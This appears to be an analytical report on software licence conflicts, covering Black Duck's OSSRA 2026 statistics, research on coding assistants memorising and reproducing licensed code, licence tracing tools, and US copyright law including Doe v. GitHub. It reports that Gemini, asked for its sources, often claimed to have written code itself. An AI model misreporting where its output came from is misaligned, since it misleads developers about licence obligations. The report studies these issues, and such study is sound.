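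Some copyright holders waive part of their licence in advance. *Open Source, Hidden Costs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 80 papers on licence management, gives the example of the GPL linking exception, which lets other programs link to a GPL library without meeting all the GPL's terms. Other copyright holders offer the same code under a paid commercial licence, so a company may already have bought the rights it needs.

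The count also leaves out some real breaches. An MIT component gets the status "no conflict" even if the company has never credited its authors, which the licence requires.

### The rise in the figures

All the main measures of licence conflicts rose between the last two editions.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebases with conflicts | 56% | 68% | +12 points |
| Codebases with conflicts, leaving out those between components | – | 59% | – |
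| Mean conflicts per codebase | 69 | 104 | +51% |
| Median conflicts per codebase | 5 | 8 | +60% |
| Most conflicts in one codebase | 1,109 | 2,675 | +141% |

Black Duck is wrong to call 68% the highest rate in the history of the series. Its own ten-year review gives 75% for the first edition, in 2015, and Synopsys (2019) reported 74% for the audits of 2017 and 68% for those of 2018. By 2023 the rate had fallen to 53%. *Ten years of OSSRA* (TechRadar, 2025), by the head of Black Duck's audits, attributes the long decline to better policies and tools and to the move to online software. The latest rate is the same as in 2018, before coding assistants were in common use.

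As with vulnerabilities, part of the increase may come from how much code each codebase contains. The mean number of conflicts per project, rather than per codebase, fell by 14%, from about 40 in the 2025 edition to about 35 in the 2026 edition.

A codebase with more projects would also be more likely to contain at least one conflict. Suppose every project has a 35% chance of containing a conflict, regardless of the others. Then 58% of codebases with two projects would have a conflict, and 73% of those with three. The real effect is probably smaller, because a company tends to use the same libraries and follow the same habits across its projects. But the average number of projects per codebase rose from 1.7 to 3.0, so the share of codebases with a conflict could have grown considerably even if each project was no more likely to contain one.

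Black Duck's per-deal figures, from the same audits, depend less on how the auditors divide the code. Conflicts appeared in 94% of deals, which Black Duck describes as "up a bit" from the year before. This is weak evidence that conflicts increased only slightly, because a rate near 100% has little room to rise.

### More components and more pairs

Black Duck attributes the increase in conflicts mainly to the growing number of components. Each new component has to be compatible with all the others, so the number of possible conflicts grows faster than the number of components. A codebase with *n* components has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The average codebase had 911 components in the 2025 edition and 1,180 in the 2026 edition, so the number of pairs rose by 68%, from 414,505 to 695,610.

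This growth is quadratic, not exponential as Black Duck calls it, so doubling the number of components roughly quadruples the number of pairs. Exponential growth would be far faster. If each additional component had increased the number of pairs by just 1%, the 269 extra components would have multiplied it by more than 14.

If conflicts had grown in proportion to pairs, the mean would have risen from 69 to about 116. It rose only to 104, so conflicts per 10,000 pairs fell from 1.7 to 1.5. The growth in components could therefore account for the whole increase without any copying by AI.

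This calculation fits component conflicts better than declared ones. A GPL library in a closed product conflicts with the product's own licence regardless of how many other libraries the product contains, so declared conflicts should grow in proportion to the number of components. That would raise the mean to about 89 and account for 20 of the 35 additional conflicts. Black Duck does not publish how many conflicts of each kind it found.

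Counting every pair in a codebase also overstates the number of possible conflicts. A library in a company's invoicing program cannot conflict with one in its payroll program if the company ships the two separately. If each codebase's components were divided evenly among its projects, with no overlap, the number of pairs within the same project would have fallen slightly, from about 241,000 per codebase to 231,000. A company's projects probably share many libraries, so the true numbers are higher and may have grown. The extra pairs could explain the rise in conflicts without AI copying, but the arithmetic doesn't prove that they caused it.

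### What the new measure adds

The 59% in the table is a new measure in OSSRA 2026. It leaves out the further 9% of codebases whose only conflicts are between components. Black Duck says the measure isolates the problems that directly affect a company's ability to distribute its product.

Black Duck's 2025 edition defines both kinds of conflict but gives a single figure, 56%, without stating which kinds it includes. If that figure covers only conflicts with the product's own licence, it should be compared with the 59% in the 2026 report, not the 68%, and a rise from 56% to 59% could easily be chance in samples of this size.

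The text of that edition suggests that it includes both. Black Duck wrote that over half of the codebases had conflicts, many of them caused by a transitive dependency whose licence was incompatible with another component's. The 12-point rise therefore probably reflects a fair comparison of all conflicts. But without an earlier value for the new measure, nobody outside the company can tell whether the more serious conflicts became more common.

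Definitions also make a large difference in research on open-source projects. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* (2024) cites a test in which the LiDetector tool found incompatible licences in more than 72% of 1,846 projects. *Ensuring Open Source Integrity* (Jahanshahi, Vasilescu and Mockus, 2026) cites a study in which another tool, DIKE, found conflicts in just over 25% of more than 16,000 popular programs.

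### The codebase with 2,675 conflicts

The codebase with the most conflicts was a large project that used Gradle, a tool used mostly to build Java programs. It contained many JAR files, the packages in which Java developers usually distribute libraries. The auditors identified 3,235 components, 2,494 of which (77%) were under Apache 2.0. Black Duck attributes the many conflicts to clashes between Apache 2.0 and several other licences, which it does not name.

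A single component might have caused most of these conflicts. If one library was under GPL version 2 only and the auditors counted each conflicting pair of components, that library would conflict with all 2,494 Apache components and produce 93% of the total. The owner could then resolve nearly all the conflicts by replacing that library. If the conflicts came from many components, they would be much harder to fix. Black Duck gives too little detail to tell which happened.

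This codebase has little effect on the average, since it contributes fewer than three conflicts to the mean of 104. But it shows how a product made mainly of permissively licensed libraries can have a record number of conflicts.

### Transitive dependencies or copying by AI

In the full report, Black Duck mainly blames transitive dependencies, a well-documented cause of licence conflicts. *An Overview and Catalogue of Dependency Challenges* cites Xu and colleagues' study of Python packages on PyPI, in which 7% of releases had incompatible licences and 61% of the incompatibilities came from transitive dependencies.

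Developers cannot rely on a package's own licence to identify conflicts, because its dependencies may have stricter terms. Oderinwale, Atkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Representing license permissiveness with partial orders*, analysed 9.3 million packages from five package systems and looked for packages under a more permissive licence than something they depend on. The rates ranged from 12.3% to 57.4%. Many of these combinations are legal, such as an MIT package that depends on an Apache library. Others may be like the pdf-writer example, in which a permissive package brings in GPL code.

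Black Duck's figures are weaker evidence that transitive dependencies caused the latest rise. The company describes "exponential growth" in these dependencies, but reports that they made up 64% of components in both editions, so their number grew by 30%, the same as components overall. In the 2025 edition, it also attributed only about 30% of component conflicts to them, less than half their share of components.

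The 64% may not be new. Black Duck lists the same ten most common licences in both editions, with the same percentage of codebases for each, although the auditors examined different companies. For instance, MIT has 92% in both and the Mozilla Public License 45%. Such a match is very unlikely by chance, so Black Duck may have reused some of the previous year's data.

In its announcement, Black Duck attributes part of the rise to copying by AI, or "license laundering", right after mentioning the codebase with 2,675 conflicts. But the full report does not mention any AI-written code in that codebase, and Black Duck does not say how many conflicts came from AI copying, there or anywhere else.

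The Stack Overflow figures show that copied fragments cause many conflicts, and an AI assistant could have reproduced some of those fragments. But the most common conflict involves version 3.0 of the site's licence, which covers posts from 2011 to 2018, so people may have pasted much of that code before they had assistants.

People also copy a great deal of code between open-source projects. Jahanshahi and colleagues traced identical files across nearly all public open-source code and found a possible licence problem in 39.4% of the pairs of projects that shared copied code. The projects' dependency lists showed only 2.43% of the copying. A fragment of GPL code in a company's product is therefore not a sign that an AI put it there.

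Rates for individual industries do not follow the spread of AI either. Between the two editions, the share of codebases with conflicts fell from 61% to 52% in aerospace and vehicles and from 63% to 54% in computer hardware, but rose from 37% to at least 58% in energy. Some of these groups are probably small, so the swings could reflect which companies happened to be for sale. Black Duck also changed its explanation for computer hardware, attributing the high rate in 2025 to heavy reliance on software and the low rate a year later to careful choice of components.

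One useful test of the AI explanation would be to compare, from year to year, only the number of conflicts that the auditors found through snippet matching. That number would still include conflicts from fragments that people had pasted, but if it did not rise, it would be hard to attribute the overall increase in conflicts to copying by AI.

### The licences of AI models inside products

Companies also ship AI models as components. In a Black Duck survey, 49% of organisations included open-source models in the software they distribute. The invoicing company might add a model that reads the total from a photographed receipt. Developers download many such models from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and the datasets used to train them.

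Some models come with licences that restrict what people may use them for, such as the OpenRAIL licences and Meta's Llama Community License. These licences may forbid uses like surveillance or medical decisions, and others forbid all commercial use. A company could break such terms even if it had published all its source code.

When a model is built into an application, the application's stated licence often omits these restrictions. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025), an audit of 1.6 million models and 140,000 GitHub projects, found that 35.5% of the steps from a model to an application replaced restrictive terms with a permissive licence.

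*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) then traced 232,270 chains from a dataset to a model trained on it and on to an application that uses the model. Licences written specifically for AI carried over from model to application in only 4.2% of cases. The code-writing model StarCoder has such a licence, but 314 of the 321 applications that used it and had a known licence did not pass StarCoder's licence on.

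An application can carry a different licence label from the model it uses without breaching the model's terms. The licence on a GitHub project normally covers the project's own code, and a program under the MIT licence can use a model that remains under its own terms. Jewitt and colleagues compared only the labels, so they did not establish how many applications broke a model's terms. The risk is that a company sees "MIT" on the program and does not check the model's licence. One application they describe, ai-gradio, uses a model whose licence forbids commercial use, but ai-gradio declares no licence, so a business that adopts it gets no warning of the restriction.

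Checking the model's own label may not be enough. Jewitt and colleagues cite a figure that 65% of models on Hugging Face have no recognisable licence label. Even a clearly labelled model may have been trained on data with licence problems. The language model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, used by 1,656 applications in the study, is under Apache 2.0. Nine of its 21 declared training datasets have no licence, and three have licences that require derived works to keep the same terms. Whether those terms bind a model trained on the data is a separate legal question. Most companies could not investigate it, because only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face declare their training data.

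Jewitt and colleagues found no tool that tracks licences from dataset through to application. Black Duck added a search for models and their licences to its scanning product in late 2025, around the end of the audits for OSSRA 2026. The report gives no separate count of conflicts involving models, and they probably account for little of the 68%.

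## How coding assistants reproduce licensed code

Black Duck attributes part of the rise in licence conflicts to assistants that copy copyleft code without its licence. A company would have trouble noticing the copying. Suppose a developer at the invoicing company asks for a function that reads font files, and the assistant writes sixty lines that are almost identical to part of font-reader, which is under the GPL. The lines have no author's name or licence attached, and the manifest does not change, so the developer takes them for new code.

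Language models can reproduce code in this way, but it is harder to establish how often they do, because programmers who have never seen each other's work also write many of the same lines.

### How a model memorises code

A language model is trained on public code and other text. During training, it repeatedly predicts the next token, a short unit of text such as a word or symbol, and the training program adjusts the model to make the correct token more likely. The model mostly learns general patterns, such as how to open a file in Python, but it can also memorize a passage that appears often enough. When a developer later types something like the passage's first lines, the most likely continuation is the rest of the passage.

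Memorisation occurs when a model stores specific training text and can reproduce it exactly or almost exactly. This process does not link a passage to its author. Projects usually put their licence in a separate file or in a comment at the top of each file, so a model can reproduce a function without the licence notice.

*Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (Catal, Rani and Gall, 2025) tested which passages models memorise. The researchers gave six models further training on code from 25 GitHub projects, then prompted them with the first half of 100-token passages from that code. The models were most likely to complete passages that were frequent and predictable, and larger models memorised more. Much of what a model memorises is therefore probably routine code that nobody would claim as their own. Models can also memorise a distinctive passage if many projects have copied it, and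 such a passage is much easier to recognise.

Catal and colleagues also found that adding random noise during training, so that no single example has much influence, greatly reduced memorisation without making the models much worse at coding. They tested this only when further training fairly small models.

Another approach is to leave copyleft code out of the training data. The Stack, a public dataset for training code models, contains 6.4 terabytes of permissively licensed code selected from more than 102 terabytes, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025). The software used to detect licences sometimes excludes permissive code or lets other code through. Licence labels are also unreliable because developers often copy code between projects with different licences. The 2023 benchmark *CodeIPPrompt* traced models' reproduction of protected code to restrictively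 licensed training data, some included deliberately and some because of such inconsistent licensing. Even perfect filtering would not remove the duty to credit permissive code's authors.

Early developers of code models rarely filtered their training data by licence. *The (ab)use of Open Source Code to Train Large Language Models* (Al-Kaswan and Izadi, 2023) examined popular models and found that only InCoder's developers had tried to avoid copyleft code. Even they used answers from Stack Overflow, whose licence requires attribution. The companies behind GitHub Copilot had not disclosed its training data, but programmers had posted examples of its copying on social media. In one, Copilot reproduced a matrix function word for word without attribution. In another, it reproduced a well-known shortcut for calculating inverse square roots and gave the wrong author and licence.

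### Why a match needs a control

Researchers distinguish several kinds of memorisation by how closely the output matches the training text. In exact memorisation, the model reproduces a passage token for token. Near-exact memorisation allows small differences, such as a renamed variable or a missing comment, up to a limit the researchers set. In functional memorisation, the model writes code that looks different from a particular function in its training data but behaves like it, and the model would not have written that code without seeing the function.

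A match alone does not prove any of these. If a developer asks for a loop that adds up the prices on an invoice, nearly every competent programmer would write the same few lines, and those lines will already exist in thousands of projects. To show memorisation, researchers need a control that measures how often the model produces similar matches with text it cannot have seen.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, measured how much of a model's apparent memorisation is good guessing. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data of the open model OLMo 2 and 5,000 from entries dated after its training ended. They gave the model 50 tokens of each passage and checked whether it continued correctly. With continuations of 10 tokens, the model matched about 7.5% of the passages it had seen, compared with an expected rate of 1.8%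 for new passages. About 24% of the apparent memorisation at this length was therefore good guessing.

With continuations of 50 tokens, the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%. The second figure came from a single passage, which was in the training data after all. Longer matches are rarer, but they are much better evidence that the text was in the training data.

Cooper and colleagues tested prose. Code is probably easier to guess, because programming languages have strict grammar and programmers follow naming conventions. A match of 10 tokens, which might be less than one line of code, therefore probably means even less than it would in prose.

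### The first benchmarks

*LiCoEval* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) is the first benchmark of whether models give the right licence when they reproduce code. Its definition of a copy is based on the legal idea of "striking similarity", meaning that two works are so alike that nobody could plausibly have created the second independently.

Xu and colleagues looked for a threshold using WizardCoder, a model whose training data is public. The model completed 10,000 Python functions from that data and 10,000 from outside it. Some completions of functions outside the data also matched the originals perfectly, so similar text alone was not enough evidence of copying. They therefore also required that the original function have more than ten lines and several branches, that the similarity score be above 0.6 out of 1, and that at least one comment be identical. Comments are useful evidence because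 people can phrase them in many ways.

By this standard, WizardCoder copied 24 functions from its training data and none from outside it. In a second test with two models, all 33 matches again came from the training data. Five developers and three lawyers then compared the 33 pairs without knowing where they came from, and on average ruled out independent creation for 32 of them.

One match was a function for reading a Google spreadsheet. The model reproduced six comments word for word and kept nearly all the variable names. The code closely resembles Google's sample code, which many projects have copied. It probably appeared many times in the training data, and the project it was matched to was probably not the original source.

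Xu and colleagues then collected 4,187 functions from widely reused files with clear licences and asked 14 models to complete them. The best coding models produced code strikingly similar to the originals for 0.88% to 2.01% of the functions. Most models could not accurately name the licence when asked, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed some ability to do so for copyleft code.

These rates are probably too high for everyday programming, since the benchmark uses code that many projects have copied and gives the model the beginning of each function. But the standard also misses some copying, such as forty lines reproduced without their comments or a long function that has no branches.

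*On the Possibility of Breaking Copyleft Licenses When Reusing Code* (Colombo, Mariani and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT (GPT-4 Turbo) on Java methods from 146 popular copyleft projects. A method is a function that belongs to a class, which groups related code and data. ChatGPT received each method's first line and description, then wrote the rest five times. The researchers compared the results with the originals using JPlag, a plagiarism detector that can detect copying despite superficial changes, and treated scores above 0.7 out of 1 as suspicious.

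| What ChatGPT received | Average of five answers suspicious | At least one of five answers suspicious |
|---|---|---|
| First line and description | 1.48% | 3.35% |
| The same, plus the rest of the class | 9.73% | 19.50% |

The score was zero for 83% of the methods when ChatGPT had only the first line and description. According to Colombo and colleagues, *CodeIPPrompt* had given a far higher estimate, with GPT-4 models returning copyleft code more than half the time when asked to complete functions from their training data. The results evidently depend a great deal on the prompts and on what researchers count as a match.

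The increase in the second row could matter in practice, because assistants usually see the surrounding code. Colombo and colleagues warn that a developer who accepts one copied method may then get more copied code from the same source. In a smaller test, adding only the class's simplest methods, which read or change a stored value, still roughly doubled the suspicious results.

But the rest of a class also indicates which variables and helper methods to use. With that information, even a programmer who had never seen the original would probably write something closer to it. Colombo and colleagues did not run the same test on methods written after the model's training, so they cannot separate this effect from memorisation.

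The best example has a similar problem. ChatGPT reproduced a method called minimumBribes, including its message "Too chaotic", and JPlag gave it a perfect similarity score. The name and the message come from a popular programming puzzle to which many people have published solutions. ChatGPT may well have memorised one of them, but not necessarily the copyleft one.

Telling ChatGPT not to copy any known implementation made no significant difference. Raising its temperature to the maximum, which makes its choice of tokens more random, lowered the number of suspicious methods in one group only from 156 to 132. High temperatures can also make code less reliable.

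### Code that looks different but behaves the same

Comparing text does not detect memorised code that an assistant has rewritten. In *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models*, Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tested four open models for this in five programming languages. They used functions from the training data that contained specific logic, such as business rules. For each function, they gave the model the preceding code and the function's first line, but not its description.

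A coding agent then ran the original function and the model's version on about ten different inputs. Meeus and colleagues counted a function as functionally memorised if it met three conditions:

- the outputs matched for at least 80% of the inputs
- the text was not a near-exact match
- a similar model that had not had the same training on the function, usually an earlier version of the same one, failed to produce equivalent code

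In one case, the original function contained fixed values for particular cities. The model wrote the function in a completely different way but used the same values, and the new function's outputs matched the original's for 80% of the inputs. The model's earlier version produced unrelated logic, and none of the outputs matched. The model probably could not have guessed such values.

Models functionally memorised 0.3% to 3.4% of functions, depending on the model and language, and memorised 0.3% to 1.0% near-exactly. For the largest model, comparing text missed 92% of the functions that matched in behaviour. Snippet matching also compares text, so it would probably miss most of them too. Two thirds of the textual matches did not behave like the original.

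The control made a large difference here as well. The largest model reproduced 1.6% of one set of Python functions near-exactly, but its earlier version, which served as the control, reproduced 1.2%. The later version reproduced only 0.5% that the earlier one did not. The earlier version probably succeeded because its training data contained similar copies or because the code was easy to guess. The control is imperfect, because the later version had more training overall and may simply have become better at writing code.

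Duplicates in the training data seem to contribute to both kinds of memorisation. Python functions that the largest model reproduced closely had an average of 4.8 near-identical copies in the data, compared with 0.2 for ordinary functions. Functions that it reproduced only in behaviour had about 83 counterparts with similar meaning but different wording, compared with 14 for ordinary functions. Removing identical copies before training would therefore not be enough to prevent memorisation.

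Those 83 related functions also make the result harder to interpret, because if that many functions do roughly the same thing, the model may have learned a common solution that belongs to nobody in particular. Functional copies probably matter less for open-source licences, since copyright protects how code is written rather than the idea behind it. Meeus and colleagues are more concerned about companies whose secret trading or recommendation methods end up in training data.

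### Rebuilding public projects

Most of these tests involved writing a single function. In *E2E-SWE*, Ding, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 models could write whole programs. They chose 186 public GitHub projects, half of them with more than 7,000 lines of code, and wrote a new specification for each. A coding agent received only the specification and an empty folder, and had no internet access. It passed a task if its program passed every hidden test.

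The agents could not look anything up, so any long passage that matched the original had to come from the model or follow naturally from the specification. Ding and colleagues took every run of 12 consecutive tokens in the generated code and measured the share that also occurred in the original. If *G* is the collection of these runs in the generated code and *R* the collection in the original, the overlap is |*G* ∩ *R*| / |*G*|.

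Here is an example with two small functions, the first from an imaginary public project and the second from an assistant:

```python
def total(lines): return sum(line.price * line.count for line in lines)

def invoice_total(lines): return sum(line.price * line.count for line in lines)
```

If each word and symbol is one token, both functions have 21 tokens and therefore 10 windows of 12 tokens. The only difference is the function's name, which is the second token. It falls within the first two windows, so the other eight match and the overlap is 80%. Other changes have different effects:

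| Change to the original function | Matching windows | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 100% |
| Rename the function | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Replace "count" with "quantity" | 4 of 10 | 40% |
| Replace "line" with "row" throughout | 0 of 10 | 0% |

The last version is still plainly the same function, so a low overlap does not prove that code is original. The overlap also depends on how much other code the assistant writes. If the second function were in a file with 80 windows and nothing else matched, the overlap would be 10%, although the function would be just as much a copy.

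A very high overlap is hard to explain without copying. One changed token can stop 12 windows from matching, so an overlap of 98% allows only about one isolated change per 600 tokens. Several models reached or came close to that level on at least one project.

| Model | Tasks passed | Highest overlap | Projects above 50% | Projects above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.4% | 30 | 13 |
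| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.8% | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.5% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.5% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.9% | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.6% | 33.3% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.4% | 0 | 0 |
| Six other models | 11.7% to 51.8% | 11.1% to 31.5% | 0 | 0 |

For 16% of the projects, Claude Fable 5 wrote programs that were more than half identical to the original by this measure. The overlap figures come from one run per model, so the exact counts could differ in another run.

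Ding and colleagues did not include projects that the models could not have seen, but the models with low overlap provide a rough control. All the models worked from the same specifications, so if common idioms or required names had caused the high overlap in some models, the others should have shown it too. Their overlap never exceeded about a third on any project.

Memorisation was not necessary for good results. GPT-5.6 Sol passed almost as many tasks as the best Claude models, yet its overlap never exceeded 14.4%. High overlap did not guarantee a pass either. On projects where overlap was above 50%, Fable 5 did slightly worse than on the others, while Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 did better, by 9.6 and 5.3 percentage points respectively. Each group had 24 to 30 projects, so differences of that size could be due to chance.

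The researchers work for Meta, whose model, Muse Spark 1.3, is one of the six others and had the lowest maximum overlap of all. They may have an interest in that comparison, but the measure is simple and they have published the benchmark's code.

The overlap figures do not show that the generated programs are copies in the legal sense, because courts do not decide similarity by counting windows. The figures also combine projects under the GPL with those under MIT, which mainly requires crediting the authors. Companies seldom ask an assistant to recreate an existing public project. The invoicing company is more likely to ask for a change to its own program, so there would be no original to reproduce. The risk is greater if it asks for a general-purpose tool that already exists as open source, such as a complete font reader.

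These results also cannot explain the licence conflicts in OSSRA 2026, because the three models with the most overlap came out after the audits.

### What models remember and what they write

A model that can reproduce a passage when prompted with its beginning may still write something else in ordinary work. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) compared these two behaviors using changes that developers had made to 140 public Python projects. In the memory test, a model received the first 40% of a passage from one of these changes and tried to continue it. The researchers counted a result with at least 90% similarity as near-exact.

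Claude Opus 5.5 reproduced 19.2% of the passages, Fable 5 15.1% and Opus 5 14.1%, not counting the third of requests that Opus 5 refused. Opus 4.8 reproduced 4.9%. None of the GPT, GLM and Kimi models exceeded 1.7%, which is about the rate for code that developers wrote for the same projects after the models were trained, so these models' few matches could be guesses. As in the Meta study, Claude models showed the strongest signs of memorisation.

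The difference largely disappeared when the models did programming tasks in the same projects. In each task, the model had to make a change that the original developers had once made. For each of the ten models tested this way, between 1.8% and 5.2% of the solutions were at least 80% similar to the developers' own. Models that had reproduced almost nothing in the memory test were in the same range as the others, so many of these matches were probably small changes with one obvious solution.

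Opus 5.5 reproduced 27 passages perfectly in the memory test, but its solutions to the corresponding tasks contained on average only 20% of the lines in those passages. It did not do significantly better on projects it had memorised.

This is closer to what developers do at a company than rebuilding a project from scratch, and it suggests that tests designed to bring out memorised code overstate how much of it reaches finished work. But Cuadron and Gupta compared each solution only with the change the project's own developers made, so they would have missed code copied from a different project. The same is true of the ChatGPT study and the Meta benchmark.

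### Tracing code to a likely source

A developer who wants to know where generated code came from has to search for similar code, because the assistant's own answer is not reliable. In *Do LLMs Provide Links to Code Similar to what they Generate?*, Bifolco, Cassieri and colleagues (2025) asked Bing CoPilot and Google's Gemini to write code for common tasks and link to related pages. When asked for its sources, Gemini often replied that it had written the code itself. Asking where to find more information worked better.

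The researchers excluded code so simple that it could match something by chance, then checked 1,520 links by hand. They judged 66% of Bing CoPilot's links and 28% of Gemini's to be relevant. Both assistants probably found these pages by searching the web after writing the code. Such a link can lead to similar code, but it does not show what the model learned from.

Some of the same researchers then built CodeGenLink, a GitHub Copilot extension that does this more systematically (Bifolco, Annicchiarico and colleagues, 2025). After Copilot writes some code, or the developer selects some, a language model searches the web for related pages. CodeGenLink extracts the code from those pages and compares it with the generated or selected code. It discards pages below a chosen level of similarity and lists the rest, with a licence for each if it can find one.

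In a test with 201 programming tasks, the search usually failed to find a close match. The researchers chose the first 101 tasks from the earlier study because an assistant had already found at least one relevant link for each, but only 26 pieces of code had a link they rated highly relevant. For the other 100 tasks, which they selected at random from a standard benchmark, the number was 11. Because of the random selection, the second figure is a better guide to how often a developer would find a likely source.

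The comparison step removes most of the bad links. When CodeGenLink required a detected copy to cover at least half of the code, about nine in ten of the links it kept were correct, and with a threshold of 80%, all of them were. Nobody knows how many sources it missed, because no collection of generated code with known origins exists to test it on. If the invoicing company's developer gets no result, the code may be new, or the search may have missed the original.

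CodeGenLink found a licence for 44% of the links, and the researchers judged more than 90% of those licences correct. Many of the other links led to blogs and tutorials that do not state a licence for their code. Some of the errors came from pages whose licence covers the text but not the code. The tool also assigns the Creative Commons 4.0 licence to everything on Stack Overflow, although many older posts are under version 3.0.

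Even when the licence found for a similar page is correct, it may not be the one that applies to the code. The page may have copied the passage from another project, as probably happened with the Google spreadsheet function. It may also contain AI-generated code, which CodeGenLink cannot yet detect. In that case, both the page and the developer's code could come from an older project that the search did not find.

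## What the law says about copied and AI-written code

AI-written code can weaken a company's control over its product in two ways. First, someone else may own the code and could demand payment or stop the company from using it. In the invoicing program, sixty lines that closely resemble part of font-reader would raise this problem. Second, the code may have no owner, so the company can keep using it but has no copyright to stop competitors from copying it. This problem would arise if a developer accepted a new AI-written PDF export without changes.

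### When copied code infringes copyright

To win an infringement case in the United States, a plaintiff must own a valid copyright and show that the defendant copied original parts of the work. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, divides the second requirement in two. The defendant must actually have copied the work, and must have taken enough protected expression to make the copying unlawful. The court used this test in *Woodland v. Hill* (2025), a case about photographs.

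A work infringes copyright only if it copies another, however similar the two are. If two programmers independently write the same function, neither infringes the other's copyright. A patent owner, however, can also stop people who came up with the invention on their own.

Owners can seldom prove copying directly, so they usually show that the defendant had access to the work and that the two works are similar. According to Debevoise's *Copyright's Big Year* (2026), the Ninth Circuit began to require more specific allegations of access in 2025. The developer at the invoicing company may never have seen font-reader, but the assistant's model may have been trained on it. A court could find that the code reached the product through that training. The owner would then have to prove what the model was trained on, which vendors rarely publish.

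The copy need not be exact. Many US courts compare software using a method from the 1992 case *Computer Associates v. Altai*. The court separates the program's ideas from the way the programmer expressed them, sets aside whatever efficiency or outside requirements dictated, and compares the rest. Suppose forty of the sixty lines read the parts of a font file in the order the file format requires. Any font reader would need similar lines, so the court would mostly compare the other twenty.

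The Ninth Circuit adds a subjective test, in which jurors decide whether an ordinary person would find the works similar. The test may not last, because a photographer who lost a case over a tattoo has asked a larger panel of the court to abandon it, according to Law360's *En Banc 9th Circ. Mulls Copyright Test Change In Tattoo Case*.

Training a model on GPL code does not make all of the model's output a derivative of that code. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, cite a 2024 decision in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* that rejected the equivalent claim about a model trained on books. The copyright owner has to identify particular output that resembles a particular work.

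The developer's ignorance is no defence, because direct infringement in the United States does not require knowledge or intent. If the sixty lines infringe, the invoicing company is liable for distributing them even if everyone there believed they were new. Service suppliers have more protection when their users infringe. GitHub's *Developer policy update* describes a Supreme Court ruling that suppliers are not automatically liable in such cases. The ruling may help AI vendors less than websites, because a vendor's own model produces the copy.

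### What follows from a GPL breach

A company that breaks the GPL's conditions loses its permission to use the GPL code. Its own program does not automatically become open source, although many people believe it does. If the invoicing company ships font-reader in a closed product, font-reader's authors can sue for infringement, but they do not gain any rights in the invoicing program. A customer also cannot share the program's source code as if the company had released it.

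The authors can ask a US court for the same remedies as other copyright owners.

| Remedy | What the owner can get | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | An order to stop copying and distributing the work | The court must find it appropriate |
| Actual damages and profits | The owner's loss, plus profits the infringer made from the copying | Evidence of the amounts |
| Statutory damages | Usually $750 to $30,000 per work, up to $150,000 if wilful and as little as $200 if innocent | Generally, registration before the infringement began |
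| Legal fees | Some or all of the owner's costs | Generally, registration before the infringement began |

Many open-source authors never register their copyright, so they cannot claim statutory damages. Their actual loss may also be hard to prove if they give the code away, but it is not always small. In 2024 a Paris appeal court ordered the telephone company Orange to pay Entr'Ouvert, a small software firm, about €800,000 for using its library in breach of the GPL. Entr'Ouvert also sold commercial licences to the library, which made its loss easier to calculate.

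For most software companies an injunction is probably the greater danger, since it could take the product off the market until developers replace the component. The company can usually avoid this by removing the component, buying another licence or publishing its source code. Linksys, whose case did much to create the market for audits, published its router code. Such settlements may have encouraged the belief that publication is automatic.

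Version 3 of the GPL also gives first-time violators their permission back permanently if they correct the breach within 30 days of receiving notice. Version 2 has no such period.

An owner or user can still try to obtain the source code through a court. The Software Freedom Conservancy, an American non-profit, sued the television maker Vizio in 2021, arguing that the GPL is also a contract that entitles buyers of the product to its source code. Even if that argument is correct, the code stays closed unless the company publishes it or a court orders it to.

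### The lawsuit against GitHub Copilot

In *Doe v. GitHub*, anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI in 2022, alleging that the coding assistant Copilot sometimes reproduced their open-source code almost word for word without their names or licences. They relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Section 1202(b) forbids intentionally removing or altering copyright management information, such as an author's name, a copyright notice or licence terms. The law allows damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, so a successful class action could have been very expensive for the companies.

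The trial judge, Jon Tigar, dismissed the claim twice. In 2024 he ruled that the provision covered only identical copies and that the programmers had not plausibly alleged any, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024). Other trial judges had disagreed about whether copies must be identical, and that September Tigar allowed an early appeal, according to Venable's *DMCA Question Certified for Appellate Court in Action Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

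While the appeal was pending, Bersh (2026) argued in the *Stanford Law Review* that courts should require an exact match when the defendant is the developer of a language model. When the match is exact, the removal is clear and the developer could have prevented it. Bersh feared that, without this limit, the law's weak intent requirement and large damages would expose developers to claims over any output that resembled a protected work.

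The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) on 16 September 2026, but mainly because of what the word "remove" means. The judges held that Copilot creates new works that never contained the copyright information, so it does not remove that information from an existing copy. Someone who photocopies a page and cuts off the author's name removes it, but by the court's reasoning an assistant that generates the same text without the name does not.

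The programmers had alleged "essentially verbatim" copies and still lost, so close similarity alone is not enough. However, CCIA's *Doe v. Github* (2026) notes that the ruling allows similarity to be circumstantial evidence that someone removed the information. CCIA, a technology trade association, had filed a brief supporting GitHub, so it had little reason to exaggerate this limit on GitHub's victory.

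The programmers also argued that the companies had removed the information earlier, when they prepared the training data. The judges declined to consider this argument because the programmers had not properly raised it in time, so another plaintiff could still try it.

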